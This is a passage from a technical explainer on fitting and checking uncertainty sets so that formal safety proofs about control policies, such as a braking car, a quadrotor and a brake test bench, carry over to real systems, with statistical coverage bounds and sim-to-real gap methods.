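Δₖ = Qₖ,₀w₀ + … + Qₖ,ₖwₖ at every step k.

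The matrix Qₖ,ᵢ follows from the model's equations and gives the effect of a disturbance at step i on the output at step k. A disturbance wᵢ is in the uncertainty set if it can be written as wᵢ = G·diag(α)·λᵢ, where diag(α) is the diagonal matrix of the scaling factors and every entry of λᵢ lies between −1 and 1.

Both α and λᵢ are unknown, and their product makes the problem nonlinear. Lützow and colleagues remove it by substituting βᵢ = diag(α)·λᵢ. The condition on λᵢ becomes −α ≤ βᵢ ≤ α, entry by entry, and the whole problem becomes

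minimize γ·α

subject to α ≥ 0 and, for every recorded run and every step k,

Δₖ = Qₖ,₀Gβ₀ + … + Qₖ,ₖGβₖ

−α ≤ βᵢ ≤ α for i = 0, …, k.

All runs share the same α, but each has its own β. The substitution is exact because, for any solution, dividing each entry of βᵢ by the corresponding scaling factor recovers that entry of λᵢ. Where the factor is zero, the entry of λᵢ can be zero.

The objective γ·α measures the size of the model's reachable sets, because large reachable sets make a safety proof fail. The entry γⱼ is how much one unit of αⱼ widens the output ranges, summed over all steps. Lützow and colleagues also measure the sets along several randomly rotated axes, so the result depends less on the choice of coordinates.

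Suppose a car coasts on an open track from a known start, and the log contains its distance at steps 0 to 5. The modeler offers two explanations for any deviation, a speed disturbance and a distance sensor error. A sensor error of up to 1 m widens each of the six distance ranges by 1 m on either side, so its cost is 6. A speed disturbance of up to 1 m/s leaves the first two ranges unchanged and widens the next four by 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5 m, which add up to a cost of 10.

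If a gentle slope adds 0.1 m/s at every step, the car ends up 0.5 m further along than predicted. A disturbance bound of 0.1 explains the log with a penalty of 1, while sensor error alone would need a bound of 0.5, with a penalty of 3. If instead a single reading at step 2 is off by 0.3 m, a sensor bound of 0.3 explains it with a penalty of 1.8, while real motion would need speed changes of up to 1.2 m/s, with a penalty of 12. In both cases the explanation with the lower penalty is the plausible one. But the program uses no evidence about the sensor beyond the log, so it can attribute a movement that the car really made to a large sensor error.

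The braking model has a bend at zero speed, so the formula for Δₖ does not apply to it directly. But if the log contains the full state, the conditions on wₖ from the single-step check are linear, and the program can use them together with −α ≤ wₖ ≤ α.

### What changes between the three relations

The program has the same scaling factors and objective function for reachset, trace and simulation conformance, and differs only in how it uses the β variables.

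Trace conformance requires one set of β variables to explain all the outputs of a run, while reachset conformance allows a separate set for each step. In simulation conformance, each step starts from the measured state, so there is no uncertainty about the initial state, and the β variables for that step must reproduce both the next state and the output.

Reachset conformance, the weakest relation, therefore produces the largest program. For the planar quadrotor with 20 steps, each recorded run adds 2,220 auxiliary variables under reachset conformance, 206 under trace conformance and 200 under simulation conformance. This is why the reachset fits took so long in the timings given earlier.

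How the constraints are written matters even more. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2025) also describes a version that uses the faces of the reachable sets instead of the generators. The number of faces grows steeply with the number of generators and outputs. In a test on connected water tanks with 40 time steps, the generator version took 1.6 seconds, while the face version had not finished after 600 seconds.

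### Compensating for linearization

Most physical models are nonlinear, so Lützow and colleagues obtain the matrices Qₖ,ᵢ by linearizing the model along the trajectory it predicts for each test case. The linear program then guarantees that the linearized model can produce every recorded run. The nonlinear model may still fail to produce some of them, because it can differ from the linearized model away from the predicted trajectory.

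Their remedy is to add uncertainty to the nonlinear model. They use the second derivatives of the equations to bound the linearization error at each step, then add the negative of this error set to the model's existing uncertainty. For any run of the linearized model, the enlarged uncertainty contains disturbances that exactly cancel the linearization error, so the nonlinear model can follow the same run.

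They tested the effect on the simulated quadrotor, scaling its disturbances from one quarter to four times their normal size. At each scale they fitted models to 20 random draws of 100 runs. Without compensation, the simulation-conformant model reproduced about 90% of unseen runs at the smallest disturbances and 70% at the largest. With compensation, it reproduced about 96% of unseen runs and every run used in the fit. Compensation enlarged the reachable sets by 7% at the smallest scale and by 30% at the largest.

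Under reachset and trace conformance, the uncompensated models still covered about 93% of the unseen runs, probably because disturbances elsewhere in a run can absorb much of the error. But they failed on about 5% of the runs they had been fitted to, so fitting alone did not guarantee conformance even on the recorded data.

Compensation works badly where the equations are strongly nonlinear. The error bounds for the industrial robot diverged because the friction force in its model changes direction almost abruptly at zero velocity. A verification tool may also add its own allowance for linearization to the one already in the model, which makes the sets larger than necessary. A piecewise-linear model such as the braking car's avoids both problems because its constraints are exact on each piece.

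### Unknown parameters and unknown equations

The discussion so far has assumed that the equations are given. Lützow and Althoff also consider models with unknown parameters, such as a car's wheelbase, and systems that have no equations.

When the model has unknown parameters, one method searches over them and solves the linear program for every candidate. A faster method first picks the parameters that make the largest deviations from the nominal model small, then solves the program once. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best parameters. But because both solve the linear program last, every successful fit allows all the recorded runs, and poor parameters only make the sets larger.

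When no equations are available, Lützow and Althoff use genetic programming, which generates random formulas, keeps those that fit the data well, and recombines and alters them over many generations. A formula with a small average error can still be useless for verification. For example, a formula that divides by a number close to zero for some rare input may fit all the training data, but its reachable sets become huge when they are computed for a whole set of inputs. The researchers therefore rank the formulas in the last five of 100 generations by the size of their reachable sets instead of their average error.

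The following table gives averages from simulated systems whose true equations and uncertainty the researchers knew. A relative size of 1 means the fitted model's sets are the same size as those of the true model. A fit counts as failed if it yields no conformant model or one with a relative size above 100.

| What the modeler knows | Method | Relative size | Failed fits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
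| Equations, and where disturbances act | Linear program | 1.00 | 0% | 0.09 s |
| Equations only; all uncertainty treated as measurement error | Linear program | 1.88 | 0% | 0.10 s |
| Equations with unknown parameters | Reduce largest deviations, then linear program | 1.02 | 4% | 12.6 s |
| Equations with unknown parameters | Least squares, then linear program | 1.16 | 0.25% | 5.0 s |
| Equations with unknown parameters | Linear program for every candidate | 1.49 | 11.5% | 20.7 s |
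| No equations | Genetic programming, ranked by set size at the end | 6.53 | 0.12% | 220 s |
| No equations | Genetic programming, ranked by average error only | 12.68 | 29.6% | 181 s |

The last two rows cover only the two nonlinear systems, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, knowing the equations clearly helps a great deal, and so does knowing where the disturbances enter them.

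Lützow and Althoff also fitted a model of EDGAR, an automated research vehicle, to 84 short recordings and checked it on 304 longer ones. The model with known parameters contained 98.9% of the new measurements, and the one with fitted parameters contained 93.6%. These are shares of individual measurements, so the share of complete runs without a miss may be lower. Enlarging the fitted sets by a factor of 1.2 raised the figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, and only a factor of 3 contained every measurement.

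The researchers attribute the misses to outliers and suggest that removing them from the data would also help. For a safety proof, the tester needs evidence that an outlier came from the sensor and not from the car's motion before removing it. The fitted sets don't provide that evidence. They allow errors of 2.82 m and 1.84 m in the two position readings but almost no disturbance of the motion. If some of those deviations were real movements, a proof about the car's true position would assume too small a disturbance.

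### When no uncertainty set is large enough

The linear program has no solution when the model cannot produce one of the recorded runs, however large the scaling factors. Lützow and colleagues show that a solution exists for every possible log exactly when the disturbances can move the compared quantities in every direction. If they cannot, the modeler has to add generators to the template or change the equations.

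For example, a car that slows smoothly from 4 to 2 m/s covers 1.5 m in half a second, while the braking model predicts 2 m. The disturbance w acts on the next speed, so it cannot change the distance covered in the current step. No enlargement of w can remove the 0.5 m mismatch, so the program is infeasible.

Adding a disturbance of ±0.5 m to the distance equation makes the program feasible, but it also lets a stopped car move half a meter closer to the obstacle at every step, so the safety query would return SAT for every policy.

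A better update computes the distance from the average of the old and new speeds, as d' = d − 0.25(v + v'), which gives the correct 1.5 m. It is slightly off only when the car stops partway through a step, where under full braking it overestimates the distance covered by at most 0.125 m. The modeler can cover this error with a disturbance that only moves the car away from the obstacle, so the stopped car no longer creeps forward.

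Finding a feasible solution is less informative than finding none. If every output has its own error term, the optimization program for reachset or trace conformance always has a solution that fits the data. Feasibility then doesn't show whether the equations are right, and the only sign of a structural fault is an implausibly large scaling factor.

### Late brakes: a wider set or one more state

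The car whose brakes act one step late is an example. Its log contains four residuals of zero and one of 2.0 m/s, at the step where the policy first commands braking. The linear program is feasible, and the smallest symmetric set is |w| ≤ 2.0.

That set makes the model useless. Full braking removes 2 m/s per step and the disturbance can add 2 m/s back, so the model's car need never slow down. While coasting, it can speed up from 4 to 6 to 8 m/s. With the original policy, the worst run goes from 10 m to 8, 5 and 1 m, and the query returns SAT. No real car would produce this run, because the disturbance would have to match a downhill slope of about 24 degrees. A policy that brakes fully from the first moment also fails, because the car can stay at 4 m/s and reach the obstacle after five steps. A one-sided set, from −0.1 to 2.0, doesn't help because only the upper end causes these failures.

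The model is still sound because it contains every step the late-brake car takes. But the counterexample is spurious, since it shows a coasting car accelerating to 8 m/s. Narrowing the disturbance to 0.1 again would bring back the misleading UNSAT result.

The pattern of the residuals suggests another repair. Slopes and gusts would produce residuals at all kinds of moments, but this one appears exactly when the command changes. A residual that the tester can predict from earlier entries in the log usually means that the model lacks a state variable. Here the missing variable is the previous command, p, which the brakes are still carrying out:

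d' = d − 0.5v

v' = max(0, v − 0.5p + w), with |w| ≤ 0.1

p' = u

The car starts with p = 0 because it has been coasting. With these equations, all five residuals of the late-brake car are zero, within the original bound of 0.1. The extra variable adds little to the query because it only copies the policy's output into the next step.

The table shows the worst run of the new model, with w = 0.1 throughout, for the original policy and for one that brakes as soon as d ≤ 8.5.

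| Step | Brake at 6.5 m: d (m) | v (m/s) | Applied braking (m/s²) | Brake at 8.5 m: d (m) | v (m/s) | Applied braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.1 | 0 | 8 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.95 | 4.2 | 0 | 5.95 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.85 | 4.3 | 4 | 3.85 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |

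For the original policy, the query returns SAT, and this time the violation is real. Even with the most favorable disturbances, the car stops at 1.5 m, inside the forbidden zone. The policy that brakes at 8.5 m issues its command one step earlier, which exactly offsets the delay. Its worst run stops at 2.5 m, so the query returns UNSAT, which proves the policy safe for a car with delayed brakes. The same policy would have failed under the widened model.

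The new model excludes brakes that respond at once, so it does not contain the old model. It predicts 4 m/s at the onset where a car with such brakes has already slowed to 2 m/s. If the brakes are sometimes late and sometimes on time, the model should let the applied braking take any value between p and u. The policy that brakes at 8.5 m still stops at 2.5 m in the worst case, because late brakes are the worst this model allows.

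It also matters that the delay never exceeds one step. If the brakes took two steps to respond, the new policy would stop at 0.25 m, as in the run on the left of the table. The tester therefore needs fresh runs under the new policy, which begins to brake at 8 m, because the old logs contain no braking that starts there.

### Updating a fitted model after a change

In real projects, modelers usually combine the two repairs, as Lützow, Urbano and colleagues did in experiments on an automotive brake test bench. The bench's hydraulic unit reacts to a pressure command only after 0.14 seconds, or about nine time steps. Their model represents this delay by storing the nine most recent pressures as state, just as the braking model now stores the last command. They covered the remaining mismatch with six uncertain quantities and fitted the bounds on these with the linear program for reachset conformance.

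The data came from eight brake applications, T1 to T8, each from the equivalent of 100 km/h. The disk was hot or cold, dry or wet, and in one case corroded. When the researchers fitted a separate model without uncertainty to each run, the gain that governs how fast pressure builds ranged from 2.2 to 4.1, so no single value suited all conditions. They held back T1 and T2 and fitted one model with uncertainty to the other six runs. Its reachable sets also enclosed the two held-back runs.

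This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each condition in T1 and T2 had occurred in at least one of the other runs, and all eight runs used the same pressure command. The researchers say that a useful guarantee would need many more runs and more varied inputs.

Next, they doubled the proportional gain of the pressure controller, so that it reacts more strongly to the difference between commanded and actual pressure, and recorded a new run, T9. Pressure built up faster, and the old model did not cover part of the run between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They then updated the uncertainty set without changing the equations, which gave the following factors.

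| Uncertain quantity | Factor before | Factor after |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the pressure response | 1.30 | 1.71 |
| Offset in the pressure change | 0 | 0 |
| Drift of the friction coefficient | 0 | 0 |
| Offset in the measured pressure | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Offset in the measured torque | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Initial friction coefficient | 0 | 0 |

The updated sets necessarily enclose all of T9, because the researchers fitted them to it. The first factor shows a drawback of widening around a fixed center. Its range around the nominal gain of 2.66 grew from 1.36–3.96 to 0.95–4.37. The new controller builds pressure faster, but the updated model also allows pressure to build more slowly than before, which is the dangerous direction for a brake. Refitting the nominal gain might have avoided this. The torque offset nearly tripled, perhaps because treating part of the change as measurement error gave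 the program a lower objective value.

In place of the old recordings, the update used the constraint that the new uncertainty set must contain λ times the old one, where λ is a forgetting parameter between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 is the right choice if the system has not changed, because the set can then only grow and the model still allows all the old runs as well as the new ones. With λ = 0 the old set has no influence on the fit.

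Lützow, Urbano and colleagues chose λ = 0.99, which lets each update shrink the set by at most 1%, so halving it would take at least 69 updates. Their caution makes sense because T9 was the only run with the new controller. The earlier runs were still the best evidence about most of the disk conditions, and a smaller λ would have discarded that evidence because of one brake application.

After a design change, there may be no new runs. In that case, the researchers suggest enlarging the old set by a margin based on engineering judgment and repeating the analysis, with no statistical guarantee until new measurements arrive. Such a margin can cover a somewhat stronger or weaker response, but it would not have made the braking model account for a new delay. As after any change to the transition relation, the solver must then rerun the safety query.

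## What a finite number of passed runs proves

Passed runs can establish a lower limit on the coverage probability, which is the probability that the model allows a new run of the target system, but they cannot prove containment. The limit depends on the number of runs, whether the modeler fitted the model to those same runs, and whether future runs will come from the same source as the recorded ones.

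### A model fixed before the tests

Suppose the modeler settled on |w| ≤ 0.1 before anyone recorded the braking car. Each new run lies outside the model with some unknown probability p. If the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), that probability is below 5%. After n passes and no failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that

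p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 300 passed runs the bound is about 1%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that a tester who always reasons this way will state a false bound at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% probability of being good. The number of runs needed grows slowly as the 5% is lowered. Lowering it to one in a million changes the bound from 3/n to 13.8/n, so reaching the same bound takes about 4.6 times as many runs.

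Testers can easily overestimate how many independent runs they have. Bosch's pedestrian test had 20,084 test cases, but they came from 420 people on one street. Someone who walks too fast in one 1.6-second excerpt probably does so in the next one too, so the number of independent observations is closer to 420. If there had been no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.7% for 420 observations and 0.015% for 20,084. Runs from a directed search don't count as independent, because the optimizer chose them based on earlier results.

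If one of the n runs fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, provided the modeler does not change the model. If they widen the uncertainty set to cover the failed run, they have fitted the model to the data, and the bound must be calculated differently.

### A model fitted to the same runs

A fitted model passes every run used in the fit, so those passes alone are not evidence that it covers new runs. The fewer of those runs determined the fit, the stronger the evidence that it does. Suppose the modeler sets the limit on |w| to the largest residual in n runs, so one run determines the fit. A new run falls outside the model only if it contains a larger residual than all n earlier runs. If all n + 1 runs come from the same source, each is equally likely to contain the largest residual, so the new run falls outside the model with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1).

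The same argument works for the linear program, which fits d scaling factors. Imagine fitting the model to all n + 1 runs. At most d of them determine the solution, in the sense that removing one would change it. Lützow and colleagues call these the support test cases. If the new run is not among them, the fit without it gives the same uncertainty set, which therefore allows the new run. Since the new run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, the expected coverage is at least

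1 − d/(n + 1).

This is an average over all the data sets the tester might have collected, and any one of them may be unlucky. Lützow and colleagues also give a bound for the data set at hand. The coverage is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with the sum running from i = 0 to d − 1.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n, so the sum is the probability of fewer than d failures in n runs when each run fails with probability ε. For d = 1 the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a model with one fitted factor needs as many runs as a fixed model. The table gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence.

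| Fitted factors | Runs for 95% coverage | Runs for 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 |
| 3 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 181 | 913 |
| 6 | 208 | 1,049 |

Lützow and colleagues require much more confidence for their pendulum, which has five factors under trace conformance. With 500 runs, the coverage is at least 95% with a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶, and raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. They also tested the bounds by fitting 2,400 pendulum models to different random data. The coverage fell below the limit for 99% confidence in only 5 cases, while the theory permits 24. One reason is that, on average, only 2.2 to 2.7 runs determined the fits with five factors.

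The number of factors is partly the modeler's choice. For the industrial robot, a separate factor for every uncertain quantity would have required at least 24 factors, and with that many, 200 runs guarantee an expected coverage of only 88%. The researchers instead fixed several directions in advance from reserved data and fitted seven factors for trace conformance, which raised the guaranteed expected coverage to 97%. However, a poorly chosen direction makes the sets larger than necessary.

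The brake bench from the previous section had far too few runs for any such guarantee. Lützow and colleagues fitted six factors to six runs, so the guaranteed expected coverage is 1 − 6/7, or 1/7. Raising it to 95% would take 119 runs. At 95% confidence, the coverage guaranteed by the six runs is below 1%. These guarantees also assume that the nominal parameters came from other data, but the researchers fitted them to the same six runs. The two runs they held back are better evidence. If those had been random draws, the zero-failure bound would put the coverage above 22% at 95% confidence.

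Guarantees for separately fitted components can be combined by adding up the components' factors. The combined brake model has 18 factors for the hydraulic unit and three for friction. With 21 factors and eight runs, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing about a ninth run.

### Setting runs aside for calibration

A modeler can keep the coverage guarantee from weakening with each fitted factor by holding some runs back, a method called split conformal prediction. The modeler first fits the model to the other runs. For each of the m held-back runs, called calibration runs, they compute the factor by which the whole uncertainty set would have to grow or shrink to just allow that run, and they rescale the set by the largest of these factors. Only this one number depends on the calibration runs, so the expected coverage is at least 1 − 1/(m + 1), however many factors the first fit had.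 A modeler who accepts a failure probability of δ can use a smaller factor, the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of the m. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest.

Lützow and colleagues compared fitting to all the runs with the split method on their quadrotor, using 16 factors and 200 runs. The full fit guarantees an expected coverage of 92%. The split method guarantees the same expected coverage with only 12 calibration runs, but its coverage varies more because it depends on so few runs. The guaranteed confidence that coverage exceeds 90% was 86% for the full fit and 72% for the split method. In 50 repetitions, the full fit always covered at least 90% of the unseen runs, while the split method fell short in up to 12 repetitions.

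This comparison keeps the expected coverage equal, so the calibration set has to be small. A modeler who set aside 100 of the 200 runs would be guaranteed an expected coverage of 99%, though the sets would probably be larger. That may be the better choice for a model with many factors and a few hundred runs.

### Coverage per step and coverage per run

Some methods count single steps instead of whole runs, which makes their guarantees look stronger. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure how far a real robot ends up from the model's prediction after one model step. They draw N random pairs of a starting state and an input, run the robot from each, and take the largest deviation as the sim-to-real gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the deviation for a new pair drawn the same way exceeds this gap with probability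 at most ε. The formula is the same as for a single fitted factor, with steps in place of runs.

A safety proof applies to a run only if the model covers every step of it. Suppose the model covers a random step of a random run with probability 99.9%. A run of 100 steps then contains 0.1 uncovered steps on average, so by the union bound, the probability that it contains at least one is at most 10%. This guarantees only that the model covers a whole run with probability at least 90%. Assuming independent errors would barely improve this figure, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is also about 90%.

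The guarantee can vanish for longer runs. Suppose a car's brakes respond late, and the car begins to brake exactly once in every run of 1,000 steps. If the model fails to cover only that step, it covers 99.9% of the car's steps, but it covers no complete run because every run includes a step it misses.

Counting steps instead of runs doesn't reduce the data needed either. To guarantee 99% coverage for runs of 100 steps, the tester has to show that the failure probability per step is at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 independent steps. Recording 300 complete runs, also 30,000 steps in total, gives the same guarantee directly, and the steps within a run don't have to be independent. Lützow and colleagues accordingly count a run as covered under simulation conformance only if the model allows all of its steps. The recorded runs also have to be as long as the horizon of the unrolled query,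 because coverage over ten steps doesn't guarantee coverage of the eleventh.

Akella and colleagues use random simulation instead of a solver. They add a random disturbance to the model, uniformly distributed up to the size of the measured gap, simulate the controller many times, and record the smallest safety margin. They applied this to a walking robot and to the wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, modeling both as unicycles, and report that the resulting controllers worked on the hardware without further tuning. But independent random disturbances tend to cancel out over a run, while a real error may always push in the same direction, as a slope does for the braking car. An unrolled query covers that case because the solver can set w = 0.1 at every step.

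### What the proof adds to testing the policy directly

Coverage per run combines easily with a safety proof. After an UNSAT result, a run of the target system can violate the property only if it lies outside the model, so

P(violation) ≤ P(run outside the model).

With 300 passed runs of a fixed model, the probability of a violation is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence.

For one policy and one property, the proof adds nothing to the statistical guarantee, because the tester could have got this result without a model or a solver. Every run that passed the conformance test was also a run without a violation, and 300 such runs give the same bound of 3/n. When the model is fitted, testing the policy directly gives a tighter bound. With five factors and 181 runs, direct testing bounds the probability of a violation at about 1.7%, compared with 5% through the model.

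The model is useful when the tester wants to reuse the runs. Whether a run lies outside the model doesn't depend on the property, so a single bound covers every property the solver proves, including any proposed later. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for systems under development, where every change would otherwise mean repeating the analysis for each property. The tester can also check a new property on the old logs. But a property chosen to suit those logs, such as "the car never comes closer than the smallest recorded distance", is fitted to the data, and the tester has to account for that.

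Reusing passed runs across policies would be more useful than reusing them across requirements, because developers retrain policies far more often than they write new requirements. But a new policy changes the distribution of runs, so the old runs don't limit how often the model can fail under that policy. If every policy needs a fresh set of runs, the tester might as well check those runs directly for violations of the requirements.

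One way around this is to record runs with random actions. Suppose the car coasts or brakes at each step with equal probability. Any policy that chooses between these two actions matches the random choices for k steps with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a given set of runs is at most 2ᵏ times as likely under the policy as under random actions. For the five steps of the braking example, the factor is 32, so about 9,600 passed runs bound the failure probability at 1% for all such policies at once, even those trained afterwards. That many runs is realistic in a simulator, but for 20 steps the factor exceeds a million, which makes the number of runs needed impractical.

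The proof also covers events too rare to show up in a sample. If the disturbance is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, it will exceed 0.09 in all four steps that affect the stopping distance in about six runs per million. A few hundred direct tests will almost certainly miss that case, but the solver has checked it. However, the tester can rely on this result only by assuming that the disturbance never leaves its range, which needs support from physics or from some other assumption about the target system.

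### When conditions change

A new policy is one of many ways future runs can differ from the recorded ones, which statisticians call distribution shift. Suppose 1% of the test drives are on wet roads, and the model covers none of these. The model still has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 runs, because the sample may include no wet roads. In a winter when 30% of drives are on wet roads, coverage falls to 70%.

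If no set of runs is more than c times as likely in operation as in the tests, the probability of an uncovered run is also at most c times as high in operation. In the example, c is 30, so the bound of 1% becomes 30%. But the tester has to know c to use this bound, and c is infinite if operation includes conditions that could not occur in the tests, such as snow.

Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantees do not hold under changed operating conditions. If engineers design the test cases, for instance to excite the system strongly, the guarantee covers runs designed that way, not normal use. After a change to the system, earlier runs no longer count, so the brake bench's single run with the new controller gave practically no guarantee.

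Testing each condition separately gives a bound that doesn't depend on how common the condition is. If the model passes 300 runs on dry roads and 300 on wet roads, the bound of about 1% applies to each, and so to any mixture of the two. Each added condition takes another 300 runs, so the 96 combinations of temperature and surface that the brake researchers list would take 28,800 brake applications. To be 95% confident that all 96 bounds hold at once, the tester would need about two and a half times as many.

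### From sampled states to all states

Another approach makes an assumption about the target system instead of about future runs. If the mismatch between model and simulator changes only gradually with the state and the action, a tester who measures it on a fine grid knows roughly how large it can be between the grid points. The limit on its rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the mismatches at any two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points.

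Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, turn this idea into a bound γ(x, u) on the difference between the next state in the simulator and in the model. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose sample points so that every state lies within a distance εx of a sampled state and every action within εu of a sampled action.
2. Run the model and the simulator for one step from every combination, and record the difference.
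3. Train a neural network whose output is at least as large as every recorded difference.
4. Add an allowance for the points in between, equal to L₁√(εx² + εu²) + L₂εx + L₃εu.

L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and L₂ and L₃ are the Lipschitz constants of the difference with respect to state and action, respectively. The result involves no probability and covers every state and action in the chosen region, so it applies to any policy and to runs of any length that stay in that region. The modeler can use γ as the uncertainty in the transition relation, and the induction from the first section then extends a proof about the model to the simulator.

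For a wheeled robot in the simulator Gazebo, the network's output at the sample points was at most 0.11 m in one direction and 0.08 m in the other. A controller designed for the model alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function brought it to its target. A pendulum in the simulator PyBullet left its permitted range of angles under the first kind of controller and stayed within it under the second. Data collection and training for the robot took about a day and a half.

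The allowance for unsampled points is large, though. For the wheeled robot, the formula gives about 0.2 m, which is more than the largest value at the sample points. The total in the worse direction is then about 0.3 m per step, which is as far as the robot can drive in that direction in one step. Halving both distances would halve the allowance but, with two state variables and two inputs, would require 16 times as many samples.

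The guarantee for unsampled states also depends on the Lipschitz constants L₂ and L₃. They are unknown for a simulator with hidden code, so Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate them from samples. Suppose a tester samples the braking car's speed every 0.1 m/s, and a software fault disables the brakes between 3.02 and 3.08 m/s. If the samples miss the fault, it affects neither the recorded differences nor the constants estimated from them, so the guarantee may not hold at those speeds.

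The method also assumes that the simulator's next state depends only on the state and action represented in the model. A braking delay violates this assumption, and resetting the simulator at every grid point can hide the delay, as it can in single-step checks.

### Simulators with random behavior

The 2025 method treats the simulator as deterministic, which can lead to serious failures. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They had designed the controller with an earlier deterministic gap function from *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024). The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs that started from the same position in a simulator with random noise.

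Their new version repeats each sampled step 1,000 times and compares the average result with the model. It needs an upper limit on the variance of the simulator's next state, in addition to the Lipschitz constants. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how far the measured average is likely to be from the true one. The researchers state a guarantee of 95.95% for the new TurtleBot controller, which had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and 93.8% for a pendulum.

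With the variance limits, tolerances and sample size printed in the paper, its formula gives about 57% for the TurtleBot rather than the reported percentage, so at least one of the printed numbers is probably a misprint. Chebyshev's inequality also applies to each state and action separately, not to all of them together. The bound is also very loose, since it allows a position error of 0.112 m in a step of 0.01 s, during which the robot can drive at most 0.01 m.

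More importantly for containment, the guarantee covers only the expected next state. If a simulator's disturbance is 0.3 or −0.3 m/s with equal probability, its average is zero, but every step it affects falls outside the braking model's limit of 0.1. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and leave individual trajectories to future work. Counting the runs proves more about the case tested. With no collision in 1,000 runs, the probability of a collision from that starting position is at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

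Two other groups compare complete runs of random systems. In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021) call two systems conformant if, for every property in a given family, their probabilities of satisfying it differ by less than a tolerance c. A typical family is "the car settles in its lane within t seconds", for all values of t. The probability never falls as t increases, so each system has a curve of probabilities, and a single statistical test can compare the two whole curves.

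Wang and colleagues found that a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain did not conform to the full model in its startup time, and that a simplified model of a power grid did not conform in its largest voltage deviation. Sufficiently large neural networks for lane keeping conformed to the conventional controller they were meant to replace, but a small one did not.

If a model violates one of the tested properties with probability q, a conformant system violates it with probability below q + c. This guarantee doesn't fit the environment models used in unrolled queries, which allow a range of disturbances without assigning probabilities to them. The test also requires sampling how often the target system satisfies the property, which is close to testing the property directly. Qin and colleagues also object that two systems can have nearly equal probabilities of violating a property while their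 individual runs look completely different.

Qin and colleagues instead require that, under the same input, a run of one system stays within a distance ε of a run of the other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They estimate ε from sampled pairs of runs by conformal prediction. If the first system keeps a safety margin of c with a probability of at least 1 − δ′, the second keeps a margin of c − ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ − δ′. The undisturbed model of the braking car stops at 3 m, so a tolerance of 0.4 m that holds in 95% of runs guarantees a distance of at least 2.6 m with a probability of at least 95%.

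In the case studies, the loss ε was often too large for the transfer to prove anything. In one comparison of two controllers for a simple vehicle model, the first kept a margin of 0.30 in 95% of runs and ε was 0.71, so the transferred margin was −0.41. The second controller's actual margin was 0.11. For two learned lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, ε was 1.88 and the permitted deviation from the lane center was 2.25. The first controller would have had to stay within 0.37 of the center for the transfer to prove anything, but the runs started up to 1 away from it. Part of the problem is that the definition compares independent random runs, so even two copies of the same noisy simulator can fail it.

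Qin and colleagues also consider the case where the frequency of each input is unknown, which partly addresses distribution shift. For the simple vehicle, they divided the starting positions into 25 cells, recorded 650 runs in each, took the largest of the 25 distance bounds, and added a Lipschitz allowance for the positions in between. The bound rose from about 0.71 to 0.82, and at least 99.96% of new runs stayed within it, against a target of 90%. Because the bound holds for each starting position separately, it remains valid if some positions become more common than they were in the tests. It does not cover changes in the vehicle itself, such as worn brakes, which can alter the runs from every starting position.

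## Where verified policies failed outside the model

Most of the faults in the earlier sections were examples involving a hypothetical car. A few research groups have found real faults, either by running verified policies on hardware or by checking policies from a simulator against a separately written model. In most cases, they could tell which part of the model was wrong.

### The F1/10 racing car

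In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained policies to steer the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, through hallways with right-angled turns. They tried to verify the policies, then used twelve of them to drive the real car. The policies' only input came from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but verification became too slow beyond about 40, and these twelve policies used only 21.

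The environment model had two parts. One was a standard set of driving equations for position, speed and heading, with a constant throttle, a top speed of about 2.4 m/s and no sideways slip. The other calculated the LiDAR readings by geometry. If the shortest line from the car to a wall is D meters long, and a ray leaves at an angle φ from that line, the reading is D/cos φ, up to 5 m. For a wall 3 m away, the reading at 30° is 3.46 m. Neither part included a disturbance, so the model produced exactly one scan for each position and heading.

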